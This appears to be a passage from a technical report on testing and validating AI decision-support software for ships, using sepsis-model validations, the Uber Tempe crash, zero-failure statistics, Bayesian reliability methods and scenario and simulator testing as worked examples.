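Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic, a maker of hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version used logistic regression, a simple kind of machine learning that adds up risk factors, weighted using data on past patients, and converts the total into a probability.

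In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation of the model, in which people other than the developer tested it on their own patients, and other groups followed. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) summarises the earlier results for admitted patients at the usual alert setting as a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would have identified 33, missed 67 and raised about 240 false alerts.

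The model may have looked better in development partly because its inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order comes too late to be much help. Similarly, an engine model whose inputs include the start of a standby pump may flag failures that the engineer has already noticed and dealt with.

These results no longer apply to hospitals that have moved to the second version, which Epic released in 2022. It uses a different method that combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. When they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who didn't, the new version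 gave the first patient the higher score in 82% to 92% of pairs, depending on the site, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version. Guessing would give 50%. Epic's own figures for the new version, 83% to 86%, were consistent with these results.

The sites still differed a great deal:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
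| Alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they had no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share caught if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

If the Michigan hospital had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row is calculated from the rows above it. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. Leaving them out is fair for measuring the scores' accuracy, but a measure of dependability has to include them, because a doctor who needs a warning about these patients gets none.

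The number of false alerts also depends on how they are counted. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. If every score above the threshold counts as an alert, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours before sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another study of the second version, found that 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis but only about 4% of individual alerts were correct. A seller of engine monitoring could likewise report results per voyage or per alarm, and the buyer should ask for both. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

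All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study can't show how well it works without that adjustment. The study also didn't measure whether fewer patients died. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

The best test before going live is a silent trial, in which the model runs on a hospital's current patients without showing staff its alerts. A shipping company could do the same on each new ship. A few months of silent running would give a good estimate of the false alarm rate and a reasonable threshold, but very little information about sensitivity. Oregon's 2,326 sepsis cases were enough to measure sensitivity to within about two percentage points. But if the software detects 12 of a fleet's 20 pump failures, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

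### The pedestrian in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In its report, the NTSB reconstructed how the software had classified Herzberg and where it had predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
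|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

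Each time the software changed its classification of the object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore repeatedly treated the object as standing still or moving along the road, although the full series of positions showed it crossing. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

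The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late to do so, so the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

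A precaution against false alarms used up most of the remaining time, although the software did not dismiss Herzberg as a false alarm. The loss of her tracking history probably mattered more. Radar had first detected her more than 100 metres away. Within the software's braking limits, the car needed roughly 40 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about two seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact it was too late to stop, but hard braking could still have made the collision less severe.

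Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, leaving the operator as the remaining safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

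The car's perception software very probably used machine learning, though the report doesn't describe it that way. But engineers had chosen to make the car discard the tracking history, wait one second and avoid hard braking once a crash was unavoidable. A better classifier would have helped in this case, but those rules would still have applied to the next object that was hard to classify.

Uber's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. A direct test would have used a dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed road at night, away from any crosswalk. Engineers could also have fed the software an object whose label kept changing, to see whether the software still predicted the object's path correctly. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber changed the software after the crash to keep the tracking history, and told the NTSB that the new version would have braked more than four seconds before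 impact. Software rewritten after this crash should at least handle the same situation, so a stronger test would vary the person's speed, the lighting and what she was pushing.

On a ship, the equivalent could be a program that warns the engineer only after a diagnosis has stayed the same for ten seconds. Suppose a generator is losing oil pressure as the ship rolls, and the diagnosis changes every six seconds between low oil, a faulty sensor and a worn pump. The timer restarts at each change, so the engineer never gets a warning. The program should time how long the generator has been abnormal, whatever the suspected cause, and then warn that the cause is uncertain.

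### How far the comparison goes

These cases show that certain faults can happen and how to look for them. Three were chosen because they ended in accidents, and the sepsis model because its early results were poor, so they cannot be used to estimate how often software on ships will fail. They also suggest that machine learning adds new ways to fail without removing the old ones. A trained model can still lose its input or receive a false reading, and engineers still have to write rules for what the system does when that happens.

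The software on Royal Majesty, the 737 MAX and the Uber car controlled the vehicle. A system that only gives advice is safer in one respect, because a wrong output has no effect until somebody acts on it. But this protects against errors only if that person has other information and time to use it. Royal Majesty's officers had a second navigation system and more than a day to check it, while an engineer in a blackout may have only the software's screen and a few minutes.

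None of the four is a ship accident to which an AI system's advice contributed. ShipUniverse's *AI Mistakes in Maritime*, a trade article, lists ten ways AI could cause serious trouble in shipping, such as hiding a critical alarm or trusting a false satellite position. The list is plausible but cites no investigated cases. Investigators could also overlook AI's part in an accident. If an engineer asked a chatbot on his phone which pump to restart, the ship's alarm log would show the restart but not the advice.

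## How much a record without failures proves

An owner choosing an emergency system is more likely to hear that it has never failed than to hear about its failures. How much that record proves depends on how often crews have needed the system. Engineers call each such occasion, such as a blackout or a cardiac arrest, a demand. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system gives no advice, late advice or harmful advice during a single demand.

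### The zero-failure formula

Let *p* be the probability of failure on demand. If the demands are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of failure on the next, the system handles *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that fails on 10% of demands has a 59% chance of handling its first five without a failure, so a short record without failures is often due to luck.

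To find what a clean record rules out, we look for the value of *p* at which that much luck becomes unlikely. The usual limit is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

For small *p* the solution is close to 3/*n*. Drug regulators use the same shortcut, the "rule of three", for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The result is a 95% upper bound on *p*, which means that a system with a higher *p* would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the record. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the system's *p* is below the bound.

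The last column below applies the formula to an imaginary fleet of 100 ships. Each ship has one relevant emergency every 20 years, so the fleet has five a year.

| Claim: the system fails on fewer than | Demands needed, all without failure | Years for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of demands | 29 | 6 |
| 1% | 299 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 6,000 |

After six years without a failure, the company can claim only that the system fails less than one time in ten. Twenty such fleets could support the 1% claim in three years by pooling their records, but only if they all ran the same software in similar conditions.

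One failure in 299 demands raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to 1.6%. Supporting the 1% claim then takes 473 demands in total, or about 95 years. With two failures, it takes 628 demands. One failure doesn't prove that the system is bad, because even a system that fails on only 0.1% of demands has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299.

The company also has to set the number of demands in advance. If it stops after 299 demands when none has failed, but continues to 473 when one has, a system that fails on exactly 1% of demands has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%.

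All of this assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before accepting that it found none. On a ship, an engineer who ignores a useless diagnosis and fixes the pump himself may never report it, so the failure would be missing from the system's record.

### Why testing alone runs out

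The classic papers on this problem concern aircraft and other systems with extreme reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

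A 1% target is stricter than it looks next to that. On a ship with one demand every 20 years, it allows one failure in 2,000 years of service, or about six in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli class anything below ten failures in 100 million hours as "ultrareliability". An aircraft maker can collect evidence during every hour of flight, but an emergency system on a ship is idle most of the time and so produces little.

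Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only 50%. On that assumption, a program that has run for ten years without failing has an even chance of failing in the next ten.

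Finding and fixing faults during testing helps less and less, because the faults that show up most often are found first. In the command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure less than quadrupled. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

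Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which suits ships. If a system rarely receives inputs in service but a computer can test each one quickly, testers can run centuries' worth of inputs in a short time. In their most favourable example, with one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing to the one-in-a-billion target takes only 16 days. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to test, and that somebody has to decide whether each answer was right. For a ship's system, testers would also have to invent most of the emergencies, so the result would depend on how closely these resemble real ones.

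### Using what is known beforehand

These limits apply to an assessor who knows nothing except the test record. Assessors usually have other evidence too, such as the design, earlier tests or experience with similar products. Bayesian methods combine that prior evidence with the record. However, the assessor has to express the prior evidence as a probability distribution, and the choice of distribution can introduce unintended optimism.

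Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reduce that risk with a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which they apply to self-driving cars. The assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the system already meets some engineering goal *ε*, which must be stricter than the claim *p*. The method then takes the most pessimistic distribution that fits this statement. After *n* clean demands, the confidence that the failure probability is no higher than *p* is at least

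*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

In effect, this compares a system that only just meets the goal with one that only just misses the claim. The next table applies the method to the 1% claim, with a goal of 0.1%. The column for one failure also assumes that any such system has a failure rate of at least one in 100,000 demands.

| Method | Demands needed with no failure | Demands needed with one failure |
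|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure formula and its one-failure version | 299 | 473 |
| Bayesian, 90% confident beforehand | 83 | 764 |
| Bayesian, 10% confident beforehand | 569 | 1,202 |

With strong prior evidence, the example fleet would need 17 years instead of 60. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To claim that a car is as safe as a human driver, a company would need 275 million miles without a fatality by the standard method. It would need 69 million with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%.

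One failure more than cancels the saving. The last column is based on the pessimistic assumption that a good system would be extremely good. Failure would be nearly impossible for such a system, so a single failure is strong evidence that the system isn't good.

The result depends heavily on the basis for the 90%. At 95% the formula requires no demands, so the claim rests entirely on the prior judgement. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that judgement on how similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out, on simulation, and on simple safety functions that engineers can verify without machine learning. A fixed rule that infers a control fault from the state of the breakers, as in the Dali example, could perhaps justify the 90% that way because an engineer can work through every combination of inputs, but it is hard to see how a language model could.

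A good track record is weaker evidence than makers may expect. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knows only that all *n* earlier products succeeded should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five successes out of five give 86%, and it takes eight out of eight to reach 90%. An earlier product counts as a success only if it really met its target, which somebody would have had to establish first. No amount of failure-free operation can support a claim stricter than the goal unless the assessor has further prior evidence.

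### Sister ships, new routes and updates

The formulas assume that demands are independent, but sister ships share software, sensor types, drawings and often an installer. In the most extreme case, a fault affects every ship of a class or none. If the 100 ships belong to four classes, 299 clean demands then amount to only four independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 53%. The correct bound lies somewhere between these figures, and the company usually has no way to tell where.

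Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that once an assessor allows for links between test outcomes, a long clean record can eventually lower confidence. In their example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Clean tests at first raise confidence in a looser claim, but after enough of them that confidence falls, because it becomes more likely that the cases were all easy or that nobody was detecting the failures. Confidence can't fall in this way if the assessor allows for the possibility that the software has no faults, but it can still level off. With a 70% prior chance of no faults and a 10% chance that outcomes are linked, their formula limits confidence to about 87%, however long the testing continues.

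The mix of emergencies also matters. If 280 of the 299 demands without a failure were fuel problems and 19 were electrical faults, the record by itself rules out only a failure rate above about 15% on electrical faults. On a newer ship where half of the emergencies are electrical, the system could fail on about 7% of all demands without contradicting the record.

An owner who moves ships to a new route can still use the old record as evidence. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give old evidence partial credit when there is good reason to think the new conditions are no worse. In their example, a self-driving car goes from winter to summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer conditions are no worse. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving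 adds very little. The method suits a ship leaving the North Atlantic for calmer water better than one going the other way.

Software updates are the hardest problem, because a record without failures applies only to the version that produced it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as evidence for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. If the example fleet updates its software twice a year, each version meets two or three emergencies, and even three emergencies without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63%.

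Here too Zhao and colleagues allow partial credit for the old version's record. After 69 million clean miles with the old version, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new one is no worse needs another 19 million. One who is only 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessment of the old version started with 90% confidence that it met the goal, while that of the new one starts with only a vaguer belief that it is no worse than its predecessor. An owner could limit this loss of credit by keeping the part that produces emergency advice unchanged for years and updating the rest separately, although this delays repairs to known faults.

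### What the Orca AI trial shows

Orca AI sells a lookout system that uses computer vision to detect vessels and other objects around a ship. MarineLink's *AI at Sea*, a trade article, reports that the classification society Lloyd's Register tested the system on an 828-nautical-mile voyage in the Mediterranean. Across 739 targets, including small craft that show up poorly on radar, it reportedly had a sensitivity of 98.6% and a positive predictive value of 94%, with no downtime.

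If all 739 targets were real objects, the system missed about 10 and reported about 47 that weren't there. If we treat the targets as independent, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 2.3%. This is good evidence about ordinary traffic in those conditions, and it comes from a tester other than the seller. The true uncertainty is wider, because the targets shared one ship, one set of cameras and a few days' weather. The count also depends on how the testers knew what was there, since an object that every method missed would not be counted as a target or a miss.

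The trial provides much less evidence about emergencies. MarineLink doesn't report how many targets were on a collision course, and most traffic on any voyage passes safely. If five targets had needed urgent action and the system had detected all five, the upper bound on its failure rate in such cases would still be 45%.

The lack of downtime is weak evidence too. At 12 knots the voyage would have taken 69 hours, and by the rule of three, 69 hours without an outage can't rule out an average of one outage a day. A longer trial would settle that fairly easily, but sailing further in ordinary traffic would add dangerous encounters only slowly.

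### Counting near misses and minor faults

Near misses are far more common than accidents, so studies of them produce results much sooner. MarineLink also reports Orca AI's own study of 139 vessels over more than 10.8 million nautical miles, in which serious close encounters fell by 52% between the first months of use and months 10 to 12. Because the study compares earlier and later months on the same ships, it can't separate the system's effect from the effects of changes in season, route or crew experience. If the system did cause the fall, that would be useful, since close encounters are dangerous in themselves.

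Near misses can stand in for emergencies only if the system is no more likely to fail in an emergency than in a near miss. If the example fleet had 40 near misses a year, it would have 299 in seven and a half years. But most machinery near misses are probably cases in which one generator stopped and another took over, so they wouldn't show how the system performs in a full blackout.

Minor faults are also weak evidence. An engineer who loads a steel beam lightly learns something about how it will behave under a heavier load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally lacks this continuity, because it fails on particular combinations of events, not when some stress gets too high. A program that has handled a thousand small alarms correctly may still fail on the first unusual one. Zhao and colleagues raise a related objection about self-driving cars. They regard the trend in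 how often human drivers take over as useful for planning tests but not as a basis for safety claims. Fewer take-overs could also mean that drivers have become less attentive.

Near misses are much better at showing that a system is bad than that it is safe. If the advice screen goes dark whenever one generator trips, that is enough to reject it without waiting for a blackout. Frequent checks can also support a claim about one part of the system. Suppose the crew of each of the 100 ships cuts the main supply to the advice computer once a quarter to see whether its battery takes over. The fleet could collect 299 results without a failure in about nine months. If the checks are independent, those results show with 95% confidence that the changeover fails less than 1% of the time, but they are no evidence that the advice is right.

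How much any such count proves depends on what the log records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, showed that records that lump together missed events and false alarms can make software look better than it is, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. In one of their examples, a clean run after a single failure restores confidence if the assessor doesn't know which kind of failure it was, but no clean run is long enough to restore it if the assessor knows the kind and has no separate prior evidence about each kind.

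A safe outcome after an intervention doesn't show that the intervention was necessary. If the software warns of a clogged filter and the engineer switches to the spare, the engine keeps running whether or not the warning was right. Someone has to open the old filter to find out, and record what was in it along with the software version and the sensor readings at the time.

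## Testing with built scenarios, simulators and crews

A fleet of 100 ships would need about 60 years of real emergencies to support even a 1% claim, so developers have to test emergency software mostly on emergencies they create themselves. A sensible programme starts on paper, where mistakes are cheapest to fix, and moves towards the real ship in stages, because some mistakes show up only late.

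| Stage | What it can reveal that earlier stages can't |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Ways the advice could do harm, before anyone writes code |
| Scenario set | Combinations of faults and conditions that nobody had considered together |
| Simulation | What the software recommends in each scenario, and how long it takes |
| Real control hardware connected to a simulated ship | Delays, lost data and misread signals between devices |
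| Crews in a simulator | Whether engineers understand the advice and can act on it in time |
| Silent running on board | False alarms caused by this ship's own sensors, wiring and routes |
| Limited use | What crews do when they have the advice every day |
| Monitoring after each update | Faults that the update introduced, and changes in the ship itself |

### From hazards to scenarios

For the hazard analysis, IMO refers users of the MASS Code to two methods, among others: System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and RBAT, a risk assessment tool from the European Maritime Safety Agency. STPA looks for unsafe instructions, including ones that come from equipment in perfect order. Applied to the advice "restart generator 2", it raises four questions:

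- What if the advice doesn't appear? The engineers lose time working out which generator is healthy.
- What if it appears when it is harmful? The engine may still be short of oil and shut down again, as on Viking Sky.
- What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? The engineer may try to start the engine before resetting its alarm.
- What if it stays on the screen too long? The engineer may keep trying a generator that has failed a second time.

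Each answer becomes a scenario to test. A failure modes and effects analysis starts from broken components and adds further scenarios, such as a loose antenna cable. Under the Code, the scenarios should also include foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, such as a blackout, which can stop the pumps, the network and the advice computer.

### The 432 blackouts

Suppose the analysis produces these values for a blackout:

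| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Fault (6) | Low lubricating oil, blocked fuel filter, stopped fuel pump, tripped transformer breaker, failed voltage regulator, loss of cooling water |
| Load state (4) | In port, manoeuvring, at sea, at sea with one generator under repair |
| Sensor condition (3) | All working, one reading missing, one reading stuck at a normal value |
| Sea state (3) | Calm, moderate, heavy |
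| Crew (2) | Full engine-room team, one engineer |

The scenario variables make 6 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 432 combinations. A computer can run all of them in three days at ten minutes each, even if the simulation is no faster than real time. With real crews, 432 one-hour sessions would fill a simulator for about 11 working weeks, and crews who took part repeatedly would learn what to expect.

A common way to shorten the list is to cover every pair of values at least once. There are 24 pairs of fault and load state, and each test contains only one of them, so the set needs at least 24 tests. In this example 24 are also enough. One such set has these four tests with low lubricating oil:

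| Load state | Oil level sensor | Sea | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| In port | Working | Calm | Full team |
| Manoeuvring | Missing | Heavy | One engineer |
| At sea | Stuck at normal | Moderate | Full team |
| One generator under repair | Working | Calm | One engineer |

The set pairs low oil with every load state, sensor condition, sea state and crew, but never combines it with both a stuck level sensor and a heavy sea. In a moderate sea the pump may keep its suction, and if the level reading is missing instead of stuck, that at least gives grounds for cautious advice. With all three together, the oil pressure drops each time the ship rolls while the level reading looks normal, so the software may attribute the drops to a faulty pressure sensor and advise the engineer to ignore it.

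The example contains 420 such triples. Each test covers ten of them, so 24 tests cover at most 240 and miss at least 180. Covering them all takes at least 72 tests. A reasonable compromise is to run all 432 combinations on a computer, run the 24 tests with crews, and add crew tests for triples that the hazard analysis or past accidents suggest are dangerous.

Even the 432 cases are a coarse sample of possible blackouts. "Heavy sea" covers many wave heights and periods, and a fault that occurs ten seconds later may set off different alarms.

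### Searching for failures

Search methods look for failures between the listed values. The tester scores each simulated run by how close the software came to failing. For a blackout, the score could be the time between the correct advice and the last moment when it would still help. The search tries random oil levels, wave periods and fault times, keeps the runs with the least time to spare, changes them slightly and tries again. It has found a failure if the correct advice comes too late to help.

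Maritime researchers have used such methods mainly to test collision avoidance. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (2021) describes a neural network that learned from earlier simulations which traffic situations were likely to be difficult, and selected those for the next round. Most of the resulting tests were challenging for the navigation algorithm.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a program to steer two ships towards a collision with a third that had automatic collision avoidance. The program could give each attacking ship up to five new waypoints. It lost points for missing its target and for abrupt changes of course, which kept the ships' movements fairly plausible. The researchers, one of whom works for the classification society DNV, trained the program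 five times, and each run took more than five days on average. The five trained versions caused collisions in 64 to 69 of 100 traffic situations, averaging 66.8. Two other learning methods averaged 65.2 and 51.8.

These results show that the search works, but the target was an easy one, a simplified collision-avoidance system with the known weakness of dealing with threatening ships one at a time. The 66.8% figure is not an accident rate, since real ships don't try to collide.

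A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a system is safe. In one traffic situation, only the method with the lowest average found a collision, so a tester who had used either of the other two would have recorded a pass. Yet the framework that Sitorus and colleagues adopt allows a tester to deem a system safe if a limited search finds no failure. It would be better for the tester to report which methods they tried and for how long.

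### From failures to a failure rate

To estimate how often the software would fail in service, the tester has to correct for having chosen difficult scenarios on purpose. Importance sampling does this by giving each simulated run a weight:

failure rate ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *F*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

The sum runs over all *N* simulated scenarios. *F*(*x*) is 1 if the software failed in scenario *x* and 0 if it didn't, *p*(*x*) is the scenario's probability in real life, and *q*(*x*) is the probability the tester gave it in the simulations. A scenario that is 500 times more common in the simulations than in real life therefore counts as 1/500 of a run.

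Suppose low oil, a stuck level sensor and a heavy sea coincide in 0.1% of blackouts. In 1,000 randomly chosen simulated blackouts, the tester would expect to see this combination once, so the tester includes it in half of the runs. The software fails in 300 of those 500 runs and in none of the others. To correct for the oversampling, the tester weights each failure by the combination's share of real blackouts divided by its share of the runs, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is then 300 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.06% of blackouts.

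The 0.1% came from multiplying three assumed frequencies: low oil in 5% of blackouts, a stuck sensor in 10% and a heavy sea in 20%. Multiplying them is valid only if they are independent. The next table uses the same 1,000 simulated runs and changes only the assumption of independence.

| Assumption | Share of blackouts with all three | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The three are independent (5% × 10% × 20%) | 0.1% | 0.06% |
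| 90% of low-oil blackouts happen in heavy seas | 0.45% | 0.27% |
| In addition, half of the ships with low oil have a stuck level sensor | 2.25% | 1.35% |

The last assumption is the closest to what happened on Viking Sky, where heavy rolling and a low oil level together caused a blackout, and the crew had misleading oil level readings. The estimate rises more than twentyfold without any new simulations, so a seller who quotes a failure rate from simulation should also state the assumed frequencies and where they came from.

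A single failure in an ordinary scenario can also change the estimate substantially. Each ordinary run has a weight of about 2, so one failure among those 500 would add 0.2 percentage points, more than three times what the 300 failures in the table's first row add together. Even if none of the 500 runs fails, the failure rate in ordinary scenarios could still be as high as about 0.6%. The tester should therefore not put nearly all the runs into the scenario that looks worst.

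The formula also needs *q*(*x*), which is often unknown when the search adapts as it learns. A practical approach is to use the search to find dangerous regions, then sample from them with fixed, known probabilities. Weighting can't account for faults that the simulator can't produce.

### Checking the simulator

A developer can first check parts of the simulator against measurements, such as how much oil leaves the sump when an engine starts. A harder test is to predict a recorded event that wasn't used to adjust the simulator, though matching one accident doesn't show that it will match another. The simulator's error should also be small compared with the time margin in the test. On Dali, for example, the generators ran for about a minute without their fuel pump. If a simulator kept them running for 90 seconds, advice that arrived after 75 seconds would pass the test but be too late on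 the ship.

Weather and ship motion are common weak points. In *Systems driven intelligent decision support methods for ship collision and grounding prevention*, a review of two decades of research, Zhang, Taimuri and colleagues (2025) list the underestimation of real operating conditions' effects as one of the main challenges. They warn that leaving out these conditions can cause false alarms and missed dangers.

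How a simulator connects its parts can also hide problems. Sitorus and colleagues used co-simulation, in which models from different makers run together without the makers revealing their code. This is useful for a ship with equipment from a dozen suppliers, but the models exchange values only at set times. If those times are one second apart, the simulator can't show which of two alarms within the same second came first, and on Viking Sky the order of the alarms was misleading.

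A search will find failures caused by simulator errors as readily as those caused by software errors, so an engineer has to check that each failure is physically possible.

IMO recommends simulation or model tests before a full-scale test, but not as a replacement for it. A full-scale blackout test is practical because a crew can cut the power in calm, open water with a tug nearby and compare the result with the simulator. Testers will not flood a cruise ship, so they have to check a flooding predictor against tank models and the few accidents with good records.

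### Hardware, crews and the first months on board

In a hardware test, the real control, alarm and advice computers receive readings from a simulated engine room. This can expose faults that pure simulation leaves out, such as the slow polling that put Viking Sky's alarms in the wrong order, or an autopilot that does not check whether data is marked invalid, as on Royal Majesty. The tester should unplug cables, delay messages by ten seconds, send impossible values and restart the advice computer in the middle of an alarm flood.

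The next step is to test the software with crews, because correct advice is useless if the engineer can't find the valve it names. Crews should be randomly assigned to use either the software or only the printed checklist, and nobody should know the fault in advance. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether the software helped or the crew was simply good. Small trials settle little, because if 10 of 12 crews restore power within five minutes with the software and 7 of 12 do so without it, the difference could easily be due to chance.

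Drills should also include ordinary failures. In MarineLink's *Training Tips for Ships* (2025), the head of a training company recommends adding broken communications, missing equipment and missing people, because crews may face a total blackout with no experience of one. In drills with this software, the most useful person to remove is the engineer who knows it best.

In silent running, the software's warnings are hidden from the crew, as in a silent trial in a hospital. Engineers record what they find in their normal work before anyone compares their findings with the warnings, because an engineer who has seen a warning may look for a fault to match it. Ten ships running for 90 days provide 21,600 hours of operation. If the software raises 22 false alarms in that time, the average for such a period is probably between 14 and 33. Silent running can't show whether the crew would have followed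 bad advice.

Limited use should therefore start with a narrow task, such as alerts without recommendations, on a few ships near ports with good repair services. The company needs to decide in advance what would end the trial, for example a single recommendation to stop the wrong engine.

After every update, the developer should rerun the scenarios, replay recorded events through the old and new versions, and examine each case where the advice changed. Some scenarios should stay secret from the programmers, who might otherwise tune the software to the test. Fitting a new type of sensor to the ship may also require another period of silent running, even if the software is the same.

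### Testing medical advice

A medical system can go through similar stages, with written cases instead of simulated engines. Doctors can take the cases from TMAS records in which a hospital later confirmed the diagnosis. A model can answer thousands of them in a day, but somebody has already chosen which facts each case includes.

Actors can show what information gets lost before it reaches the software or the doctor. Medical schools train actors to play the same patient many times. An actor playing a deckhand with suspected appendicitis would wait to be asked before mentioning that the pain had moved, and would speak the language the crew uses on board. He can tense his belly but can't produce a fever, so an examiner gives the officer the temperature only if the officer takes it. The testers can then count how many of the important facts reached the software and how many reached the doctor.

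The users must be real ship's officers, including some who took their short medical course years ago. Testing with medical students instead would probably make the software look better than it is. The officers should work with a ship's actual medicine chest, because a written case can't show whether they would pick the wrong packet. As in the engine-room tests, some officers should work without the software, in this case with only the handbook and a doctor on the phone.

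In a silent comparison, the software receives the same messages as the TMAS doctor, and its advice is saved in a file that neither the doctor nor the ship can see. The Danish service has recently had about 13 new patients a day, with 5% urgent departures. At those rates, a year-long comparison would include around 240 urgent cases. If the software recognised 192 of them, its true sensitivity to cases the doctors judged urgent would probably be between 74% and 85%.

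The advice can match the doctor's and still be wrong. If the system and the doctor both wrongly recommend keeping a patient on board, this counts as a success in the comparison unless somebody finds out what happened to the patient. The researchers would need hospital diagnoses for evacuated patients and a follow-up at the next port for the others, including a sample of the apparently trivial cases.

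### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

All of these tests apply only within the operational design domain, so advice software, like an autonomous system under the MASS Code, should be able to detect when it has left that domain. The simplest method is a list of fixed checks. The software displays a warning that it is outside its domain if the wave height exceeds the limit, a required sensor is missing or the ship has changed to a fuel that was not in the training data.

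Fixed limits miss unusual combinations. Suppose an engine's load and exhaust temperature normally rise together, with a correlation *r* of 0.9. If *a* and *b* are their distances from average in standard deviations, a measure called the Mahalanobis distance, *d*, combines them:

*d*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²).

If load and temperature have a correlation of 0.9 and both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, their squared Mahalanobis distance, *d*², is about 2.4, which is ordinary. When load is 1.5 above and temperature 1.5 below, *d*² is 45, although neither reading is unusual by itself. If healthy readings follow a joint normal distribution, only about one in 1,000 has a *d*² above 13.8. Another method is to train several models on different samples of the data and treat strong disagreement between them as a warning. Models trained on data from the same fleet may still agree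 on a wrong answer.

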